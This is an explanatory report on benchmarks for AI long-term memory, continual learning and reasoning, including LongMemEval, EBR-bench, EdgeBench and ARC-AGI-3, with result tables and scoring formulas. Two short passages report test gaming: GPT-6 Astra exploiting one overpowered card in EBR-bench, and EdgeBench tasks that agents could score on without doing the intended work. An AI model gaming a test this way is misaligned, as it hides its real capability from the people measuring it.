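3. A second model compares each piece with the question and keeps the best 15. Neither search step is designed to work out which statement is current, and the old one may rank higher if its wording is closer to the question.
4. The reader, the language model that writes the answer, receives the 15 pieces. It has to compare the dates and recognise that the later statement replaces the earlier one. If it simply goes with the more explicit statement, it may answer "hummus".

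A search that finds both an outdated fact and its replacement would get full marks, even if the answer then relied on the outdated fact and got none. *STALE* (2026) includes traces in which the search returns old and new facts together. In one, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and the model answered correctly when asked whether the user still lived in Seattle. But for a question about what to prioritize around the house in the current climate, the search ranked the outdated information first and the best new evidence fourth. *STALE* attributes the problem to the lack of a reliable step for deciding which of the two facts applies.

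Outdated facts often reach the reader. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) examined the 32 of LongMemEval's 78 update questions whose old and new values could be labelled exactly. The old value reached the reader in 59% to 72% of cases, depending on the variant tested. This isn't always a fault, because a system needs the old value to answer questions such as "What was my favourite dip before?" or "How has it changed?"

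*PACMI* (2026) distinguishes these cases by marking separately whether an answer is correct, whether it treats an outdated memory as current, and whether it resists an outdated premise. Suppose hummus is no longer the user's favourite, but they ask, "Since hummus is my favourite, how much should I buy?" A system that recommends two tubs fails on the premise, even if two tubs is a sensible amount.

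### Agents that act on what they stored

A system may state a fact correctly and still fail to act on it, so the hardest tests use agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *When Does Memory Help?* checks the state of a simulated world at the end of the task. Its harder tasks require the agent to act on the latest value of a fact that has changed. For example, an agent would fail if it could state a customer's new address but shipped the parcel to the old one.

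Other recent tests vary what the agent must remember. According to *FlowState* (2026), MemoryArena links tasks across sessions, so that later decisions depend on earlier actions and their results. LongMemEval-V2 is a question-and-answer test like LongMemEval, but it replaces the chats with records of agents working on websites. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), its questions cover how a site changed, how to carry out a procedure on it and which failures kept recurring.

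Passing a task with a checked outcome is better evidence of flexible memory than correctly answering a question about a dip, because the agent has used the knowledge to do something. A failure is harder to interpret, since the agent may have remembered the address but chosen the wrong tool.

Knowledge in a model's weights can also interfere with a test of the memory store. Some questions in MemoryAgentBench, a collection of memory tasks from 14 sources, plant a false fact and require the system to answer according to it. *CMI-Mem* (2026) warns that the model reading the store may notice that the fact conflicts with its training and give the true answer, which the benchmark marks wrong even though the store worked as intended.

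### Long context, retrieval and memory systems compared

In October 2026, Bao and colleagues compared three approaches on the same questions, giving the reader the whole history, the pieces that RAW-RAG found, or the output of a purpose-built memory system that extracts, summarises or reorganises information. Each arrangement is an example of a harness, the software around a model that manages what it sees and does. The table lists the percentage scores and the best purpose-built system in each case.

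| Test | Reader | Whole history | RAW-RAG | Best purpose-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | GPT-4o-mini | 72.3 | 89.1 | 88.1 (MemMachine) |
| LoCoMo | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.6 | 93.7 | 93.1 (EverMemOS) |
| LongMemEval | GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6 | 87.5 | 87.4 (Memora) |
| MEME | GPT-4o-mini | 29.3 | 39.3 | 37.1 (MemMachine) |
| MEME | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.2 | 43.2 | 44.7 (MemMachine) |
| MemoryAgentBench | GPT-4o-mini | Too long | 48.3 | 43.8 (Memora) |
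| MemoryAgentBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Too long | 53.4 | 47.9 (Memora) |

The simple system matched or beat the elaborate ones in almost every comparison, though its lead on LongMemEval was less than one question in 500. Bao and colleagues designed RAW-RAG, so its scores are self-reported. The reader models are small or older, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

MEME gives a different result from the other tests. Its questions concern facts that depend on one another, so one change may alter several answers. When GPT-4o-mini was the reader, giving it the whole history worked worse than retrieval. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the whole history worked better by 20 points. To test the effect of the reader alone, Bao and colleagues also supplied only the relevant evidence, in date order. On questions about how one change affects other facts, GPT-4o-mini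 got 2% right and DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 82%. Much of what looks like poor memory is therefore a failure to reason about what the system has remembered.

Purpose-built systems do a lot of work to update their stores, but it isn't clear that this helps. Bao and colleagues found that on LoCoMo only 4.4% of Mem0's write decisions were updates or deletions. When they stopped it from changing or deleting anything, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. This is a problem for the canary because the definition of flexible memory includes updating, yet a system can apparently do well on these tests by keeping everything and leaving the model that reads the store to work out what is current.

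A June 2026 test by Long and colleagues measures how accuracy changes as a user's history grows. They asked 13 systems about 835 facts from the histories of 20 users at eight points in time. For each user fact, they asked about its current state, an earlier state and how it had changed. The table compares average accuracy at the first two points with average accuracy at the last two for six of the systems.

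| System | Approach | Early, all questions | Late, all questions | Late, how the fact changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Whole history | 52.3% | 32.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Whole history | 61.3% | 27.9% | 6.7% |
| HippoRAG-v2 | Retrieval | 56.8% | 36.5% | 13.4% |
| SimpleMem | Memory store | 52.9% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Mem-T | Agent-managed memory | 55.3% | 35.8% | 19.8% |
| Mem0 | Memory store | 32.4% | 23.1% | 8.2% |

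Accuracy fell for all 13 systems, so in mid-2026 longer histories still made questions harder, at least for models of this class. Length may not be the whole cause, because the facts also had more time to change by the later points. But a separate result from Bao and colleagues supports an effect of length. RAW-RAG scored 14.6 points lower on MemoryAgentBench when the reader received 120 retrieved pieces instead of 15.

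Long and colleagues conclude that systems fail mainly at using evidence, because a simple search missed the relevant session for only 21 of 300 sampled questions. But they used that search for every system instead of checking what each system's own search found. Their result shows that the evidence could be found, but a memory system that never stored the fact would be counted as failing to use it. The conclusion is best supported for models that were given the whole history.

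Changing the reader can affect a score more than changing the memory system. MIRIX, an agent-managed memory, scored 18.3% at the late points with GPT-4o-mini and 32.9% with GPT-4.1-mini. Developers' figures for their own products are therefore hard to compare unless the reader, the questions and the judge are the same. For example, *SAGE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its memory graph adds 7.4 to 9.6 points to the scores of three existing systems on LongMemEval, but this result needs independent replication.

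### Can a large context window replace long-term memory?

The best argument for relying on a large context window is that a system writing notes has to decide what matters before anyone asks a question. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT's memory feature on 97 questions with short histories. ChatGPT with GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, while the same model answered 92% correctly when it could read the full history. They found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite crucial details as the chat went on.

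Searching the original text avoids that loss but can miss evidence that doesn't resemble the question. If a user moves house, the answer to a question about their commute may change even though the message about the move never mentions commuting. On MEME's questions about such changes, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 48% with the whole history and 4% with RAW-RAG. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored 59% and 21%, respectively. Models that read better may widen this gap. Burnell and colleagues would give full credit to a system that reads the whole history, since they judge only what a system accomplishes.

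Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored GPT-5 at zero for long-term storage, regard large context windows as a workaround that hides a missing ability. They argue that processing so much text takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The 2026 results partly support this argument. On MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score fell from 85% with only the relevant evidence to 63% with the whole history. The histories in MemoryAgentBench were too long for the reader models' context windows.

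A context window empties between sessions, so even a system that relies on one has to save the transcript in an external store and load it again. The practical choice is then whether to reread the whole store or search it. Rereading seems better when the history fits in the window, the model is strong and the facts depend on one another. Searching is probably unavoidable for an agent that handles a company's invoices for a year.

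Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for the integrated memory that genuine learning requires, an objection that applies to both methods. An agent that finds its note about one supplier's odd date format will avoid repeating that mistake, but it may be no better at reading the next supplier's invoices. It would still get full marks on most of the tests above, because they check whether a system recovers a fact.

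## How is learning from experience measured?

Researchers measure learning from experience by comparing how well a system does after earlier attempts with how well the same system does without them. A high score alone can't show learning. For example, if one agent processes 80% of a new customer's invoices correctly on the first day and 80% a month later, while another improves from 20% to 50%, only the second has learned, even though the first is more useful.

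A rising score isn't enough to show learning either, because the later invoices may be easier. If an agent can retry a task many times and keep its best result, that result will tend to improve through luck alone.

### Gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same sequence of problems. In the stateful run, the system keeps its experience from earlier problems. In the stateless run, it meets every problem as if it were the first. The gain on a problem is the difference between the two rewards:

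gain = stateful reward − stateless reward

A hard problem lowers both rewards, so its difficulty largely cancels out. To compare tasks with different scoring rules, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the room the system had to improve:

normalized gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) ÷ (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

Suppose the weaker invoice agent scores 20, 40, 50 and 50 on four batches when it keeps its experience, and 20 on each when it doesn't. Its averages are 40 and 20, so its gain is 20 points and its normalized gain is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. If the stronger agent averages 82 with experience and 80 without, its normalized gain is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

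Normalized gain can mislead when a system's starting score is near the maximum. A system that goes from 96 to 98 out of 100 has a normalized gain of 50%, even though the two-point increase could easily be random variation. Asawa and colleagues limit this problem by including only tasks on which systems start well below the maximum.

### Retention and transfer

A system may get better at its current task and worse at earlier ones, so researchers have to retest it on the earlier tasks to find out. The table gives invented scores for an agent that learns to handle three kinds of document in turn and is tested on all three after each stage.

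| Stage | Invoices | Contracts | Tax forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any experience | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After invoices | 70 | 40 | 35 |
| After contracts | 60 | 75 | 50 |
| After tax forms | 50 | 70 | 80 |

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) defines plasticity as the improvement on the current task and stability as the average change on earlier tasks. In this example, plasticity is 40 points for invoices, 35 for contracts and 30 for tax forms. In the last stage, the agent lost ten points on invoices and five on contracts, so its stability was −7.5.

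Backward transfer measures change over the whole sequence by comparing each task's final score with the score right after the agent learned it. The invoice score fell from 70 to 50 and the contract score from 75 to 70, an average change of −12.5. Forgetting is the same quantity with the sign reversed. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages it over every task except the last, which the agent has had no time to forget. The agent lost half of what it had learned about invoices, even though its final average of 67 looks good.

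Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the agent has not yet learned. The agent scored 40 on contracts just before it started learning them, and 50 on tax forms just before it started those. An agent with no experience scored 30 on each, so the average benefit is 15 points. The survey instead measures how fast the agent learns a new task compared with training from scratch. The two measures can disagree, since an agent may start no better on a new task but master it twice as fast.

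A system can do worse on old tasks without losing knowledge. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills and specialist helper agents to the harness in stages and repeats the earlier tasks. The worst backward transfer was −34.7%, although the model's weights stayed the same and the agent carried no experience forward in that part of the test. Salesforce Research calls this forgetting, but a more likely explanation is that having more options makes it harder to pick the right one.

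Retention also affects whether improvements add up. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang et al., 2026) examined automatic methods for improving agents and found that gains built on one another only when the method included a check against making the agent worse at what it could already do.

### Learning across related tasks

Continual Learning Bench covers six domains: software engineering, radio-spectrum monitoring, disease forecasting, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each task is a sequence of problems that share a hidden structure, and a system can discover that structure only by working through the problems. Two or three experts in the domain checked that the structure was realistic and learnable.

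In the database task, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that works out the conventions early should need fewer queries later. Halfway through, the table names and some column formats change, so some of the conventions it worked out no longer hold.

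The table shows nine of the 12 systems tested. "Full history" means the model reads the whole record of its earlier attempts, and "notepad" means it keeps its own notes. ACE updates a playbook of lessons after each problem, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. The reward column uses GPT-5.4 without experience as the reference point for every system.

| System | Model | Normalized gain | Normalized reward |
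|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 22.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 19.0% |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 10.2% |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 3.5% |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | −5.6% |

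Even the best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Both columns are necessary. Sonnet with a notepad, for example, gained a lot from experience but ended up barely better than GPT-5.4 without any.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than purpose-built memory. With GPT-5.4, the full history beat both ACE and the notepad, and with Sonnet it beat the notepad. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better on both measures, with a gain of 9.4% compared with 6.2% for the full history. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history on gain. Its reward was lower, but the difference was within the margins of error.

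The gains also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Sonnet with the full history clearly learned to forecast sales and to map the radio channels, but it gained very little in poker, software engineering or disease studies. In the database task, much of its gain came from the stateless run often scoring zero, not from the stateful run continuing to improve.

Asawa and colleagues also divide gain into plasticity and stability, but they define stability as the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, which is closer to forward transfer than to retention. GPT-5.4 with the full history showed almost no stability by this definition, so its gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. All these models date from early 2026 or before, and the same ones lead the public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, so the results don't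 show how well systems from late 2026 learn from experience.

The meaning of a gain depends on how the tasks are related. Even a perfect learner would gain nothing on a fifth task that has nothing in common with the first four, and a gain on a near copy of the first task may only show recall. *AgentCL*, by Shu and colleagues (2026), criticises earlier benchmarks for stringing tasks together with little analysis of how they relate. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), *AgentCL* constructs controlled sequences of tasks in coding, online research and language reasoning to test both memory and the ability to combine what an agent learned in different tasks. A good learner should also keep irrelevant experience from interfering with the current task, which is hard to test with an uncontrolled sequence.

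Other benchmarks control the relationship between tasks in simpler ways. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, has the agent complete two basic tasks before a related advanced one, and compares the result with attempting the advanced task directly. *Continual Learning Exam* has 120 ladders of five connected assignments each, drawn from 89 professional roles. *ContinualSkillBench* arranges 100 subtasks in each of five domains by increasing difficulty. A learner's raw score could fall as the subtasks get harder, so a fair test needs a comparison with agents that do them separately. Working through the subtasks in order generally helped, but how much varied widely by model and domain.

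### Replaying a board game

EBR-bench tests whether a model gets better at Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card-based board game, by playing it repeatedly. A player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The research organisation Epoch AI chose the game because models were unlikely to have learned it in training. The benchmark uses a segment of the game that takes a person two to four hours to play through, and there are 21 objectives to score.

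At launch in July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported flat scores for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 playthroughs. The models had the rulebook, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games counted. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 outscored the models from a year earlier only because they started higher.

The models made the same two mistakes throughout. First, they took too much "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both took 2.1 points per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Second, they tried few of the 32 basic types of deck, even though the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest.

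Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure, introduced later in July. The learning score is a model's better result from the last two games of a ten-game run, minus its better result from two games in a separate run where it has no practice and must score as highly as possible at once. If those results are nine and four objectives, the learning score is five. Each result is the better of two games, so both have the same chance of benefiting from luck.

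Learning scores were at first either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. The main finding of the July report therefore no longer holds, but the improvement is modest for a game with 21 objectives. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better note-taking.

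Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra's results had again shown why a high score is ambiguous. According to the summary on Epoch AI's page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's designers, Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let players avoid much of the game's planning, so Epoch AI banned it. The best of the human testers had used the same card, and discovering such a trick is arguably a form of learning. But a benchmark that rewards one discovery so heavily is a poor measure of whether a model can improve at the rest of the game.

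An outside audit by Generality Labs found that experience could carry over only through notes and compaction, the automatic replacement of old context with a summary. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI declined to make the agents reorganise their notes regularly, because it wants to measure whether they do so unprompted. A low learning score may therefore reflect poor note-keeping, and a different harness might raise it. Epoch AI itself found that changing when compaction starts could shift some models' scores by one to three objectives.

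### Working on one task for hours or days

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measures an agent's improvement within a single long attempt. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task. The agent works for at least 12 hours in its own workspace, where it can run tests. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which marks it against hidden criteria and returns feedback.

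The score at any moment is the best result so far. Averaged over all the tasks, Opus 4.8 rose from 39.0 after two hours to 51.3 after 12, and GPT-5.5 from 36.8 to 48.4. ByteDance Seed fits the averages with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

S_max is the score's ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and a β of 0.5, the score is 20 after 15 minutes, 30 after one hour, 40 after four hours and 48 after 16 hours, so each fourfold increase in time eventually adds fewer points.

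ByteDance Seed explains the shape of the curve by treating a task as a network of small achievements, where each one makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share of the ceiling achieved, progress per unit of logarithmic time is βx(1 − x). Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and it slows again near the ceiling because little remains to be achieved.

The fit is very close for all five models tested, and also in longer runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour average to within one point. However, individual tasks show plateaus and sudden jumps. The smoothness of the average is also less surprising because a best-so-far score can never fall. Three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the data support diminishing returns more strongly than they support this particular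 formula.

ByteDance Seed reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measured the points gained in two hours on 18 tasks where models had similar first scores, and found an eightfold increase between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The similar first scores help to rule out prior knowledge of the answer, but the increase could still come from more capable models getting more work done in two hours. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, measures speed by counting actions instead, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats that count as a measure of how much experience a system needed.

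*Avalon-M1* (2026) reused 49 of the public tasks, leaving out those that had faults or that agents could score on without doing the intended work. Its teams of agents overtook a single agent after about 0.4 hours, but the differences at the end were small.

### Why did one test find learning when the other found none?

In July 2026, EdgeBench and EBR-bench reported apparently opposite results for the same two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, mainly because the benchmarks differ in what a model keeps from its earlier work. An EdgeBench agent keeps its files, so after six hours it can continue from a half-built program. In EBR-bench, every game starts from the beginning, and the model keeps only what it has written down or still has in its context.

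The scoring also differs. If EBR-bench had reported the best game so far, its curves would have risen through luck. To check for the effect of luck, ByteDance Seed ran Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1.

Luck alone can't explain the difference of 6.9 points, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning. The agents that started again lost their unfinished work as well as their experience, and some work may take longer than two hours. A cleaner test would delete the files and let the agent keep its notes.

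Feedback and familiarity may matter too. The EdgeBench judge returns scores or diagnoses during the run, whereas an EBR-bench player has to discover which objectives count. In an EdgeBench task on reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. It used feedback on each part of the work to identify the weakest part and concentrated on that. EdgeBench also covers fields that models were trained on, such as software and mathematics, while Epoch AI chose its game because it is obscure.

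EdgeBench therefore shows that agents can improve a piece of work over many hours, but it has no second task to test whether they would do the next piece better. EBR-bench and Continual Learning Bench do test this, and both have found real but limited gains.

### Is continual learning the main missing capability?

Hendrycks and colleagues make the strongest claim for the importance of learning from experience. They regard long-term memory storage as perhaps the most significant bottleneck in current AI, because a system that can't keep learning has to relearn its context every time. ByteDance Seed also treats learning after deployment as central. Training data leave out private records, internal tools and much of the trial and error behind expert work, and no fixed collection can anticipate new discoveries.

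Epoch AI is more cautious and calls it one of the biggest open questions, because a model that could learn on the job might become good at work it did badly at first. It might also acquire dangerous capabilities after release that earlier tests could not have detected.

The opposing view is that notes, retrieval and frequent retraining may be enough. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* takes the first part of this view, keeping the model's weights fixed while the system learns by revising prompts, skills and other text outside the model. The evidence that such methods help is fairly good. In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory arrangement beat having no memory for all ten models tested. Adding an elaborate memory system helped less reliably, doing worse than the harness's own memory in 11 of 50 comparisons. EdgeBench suggests that files can't fully replace context. After 12 hours, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4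 points higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, although it had the same workspace in both cases.

Epoch AI thinks it plausible that retraining focused on Earthborne Rangers would improve play and that developers have just not made it a priority. The newer models released between July and October did score higher on learning. But retraining is a poor way to teach a model one company's invoices, unless the company's records go into the training data and the new model arrives soon enough to be useful.

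Nobody has yet settled, by direct comparison on these benchmarks, whether notes are enough or models must adjust their own weights. Asawa and colleagues, for example, tested only systems that learn through context and stored text. Notes seem most likely to suffice for knowledge that is easy to write down, such as which prices are in cents. Skill is harder to pass on in notes. When Epoch AI gave the July models an experienced player's tactical and strategic advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives and stayed far below the expert. A later guide with more specific step-by-step instructions had a larger effect, but a model that needs someone else to write its instructions has not learned the game from experience.

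## How is reasoning measured?

Researchers measure reasoning by setting problems that a system is unlikely to have seen before, because a right answer to a familiar problem may come from memory. Suppose an exam asks how many handshakes there are when ten people all shake hands with one another. One student works out that each person shakes nine hands and that multiplying ten by nine counts every handshake twice, so the answer is 45. Another student remembers 45 from a book and gets the same mark. A language model is trained on far more solved problems than any student has read, so many of its right answers may also come from memory.

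Test-makers mainly guard against memorized answers by inventing new kinds of puzzle, commissioning very hard unpublished problems with answers a computer can check, or changing known problems in controlled ways. Changing known problems is the cheapest method. For example, if ten people all shake hands with one another, there are 45 handshakes. With twelve people, the method stays the same but the answer becomes 66, so a student who still writes 45 was relying on memory. If two of the ten refuse to shake hands with each other, the usual formula gives the wrong answer, and the student has to notice that.

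*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changed 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection of competition problems, in two ways. One kind of change left the original method working, and the other broke it. Models did much worse when the method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, lost about 16 points, and some models applied the method they had learned without checking whether it still worked. Problems that need a new method may also be harder for someone who has never seen the originals, which could explain part of the drop.

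### Chollet's definition and the first two ARC tests

The best-known attempt to invent new puzzles began with *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unfamiliar tasks, given its experience and the knowledge it started with. By this definition, if two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after 5,000, the first is more intelligent.

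The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, was his test of this ability. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells wide and 30 high. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle in which red line segments act as mirrors and the solver must draw the reflections of some blue-green diamonds. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right for an answer to count as correct.

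Solving the puzzles requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, which includes the ideas that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be counted and rotated. It requires no language or school mathematics. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the solution to one helps little with the next.

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, an entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the few examples in each puzzle before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, then made rapid progress. By then, the puzzles' weaknesses were also clear. Most took only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program with enough computing power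 could find many of the rules by search.

ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the grids but made the rules harder. Some rules require several steps, each dependent on the last. Others change with context; for example, a shape's colour might determine which operation applies. People took about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, often says that humans can solve 100% of them, a figure that describes the combined results of a group of people. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the average person who took ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%, and about 75% of those who attempted a given puzzle solved it. A New York University study of the first version found that the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles.

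AI systems have now passed these averages. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second. However, the foundation suspects that some earlier gains came from training on the puzzle format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the third version, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours for the numbers in a grid, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the test's name. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train it on the solutions that pass a check, so that a hidden puzzle would be new to the model only in its details.

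### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal, so the player has to experiment, work out how the game works, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help.

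Each game has several levels. The first is a tutorial that a player may finish by accident, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers ruled out letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also had programs play at random, and aimed to reject levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too alike.

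There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for competitions. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so training on the public set should help less than it did with the earlier versions.

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games for ARC-AGI-3 on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, usually for less than ten minutes, and a game could qualify only if at least two of them finished every level. The human score of 100% therefore means that each game had at least two solvers, though many had six or more. An ordinary person wouldn't necessarily finish every game.

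### Counting actions

The third version's score reflects how many actions a player needs, which brings it closer to Chollet's definition than the share of puzzles solved. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes one near the middle, such as the third of five. If that person took h actions and the AI system took a, the level score is:

level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

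The maximum prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The paper's explanation gives a range of 0% to 115%, but its printed equation applies the maximum before squaring, which would allow 132%. The first level counts once, the second twice, and so on. The table shows an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
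| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 15 | | | | 5.5 |

The system finished four of the five levels, but its score is 5.5 ÷ 15, or 37%. Another rule limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. A system therefore can't make up for an unfinished level by being exceptionally quick on the others. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

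Because of the squaring, a system that finishes everything with twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). A low score could therefore come from many slow successes. But ARC Prize stops a system when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, and a level finished right at that limit would earn about 4%, so a total of 0.5% means the system failed most levels outright.

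The formula counts only moves, so a system can reason for any length of time between them, or test thousands of plans internally, without losing points. The score therefore doesn't measure how efficiently a system uses computation, an area where people still have a large advantage. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or roughly $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

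### From 0.5% to 100%

Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* listed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 0.37%, under an earlier scoring rule that compared models with the second-best person and gave no bonus for beating that person. In the April revision of its paper, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly.

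| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
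| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The two Astra scores come from the same model playing the same games. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this contrast. Most of the gap between the two scores therefore seems to reflect how well the model retains what it has already worked out, which is closer to memory than to reasoning.

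OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same finding for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game when it could retain its reasoning, although no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with earlier models, and the 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do with its developer's own tools. ARC Prize doesn't state on its results page which harness it uses, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the scores near 100% since October probably come from the adapters too.

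Press reports exaggerated how much picking the best result inflated the higher figure. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6%, while the published announcement gave 99.9%, and that two Stanford researchers blamed such changes on repeated testing in search of the best result. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at one setting below "xhigh". Picking the best of six settings inflates a score, but the lowest of the six scores was 96.7%, so the effect here is small.

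Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapter run at maximum effort. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they won. Instead, it found that frontier models mostly either failed at a game or, once they had understood it, played about as efficiently as people.

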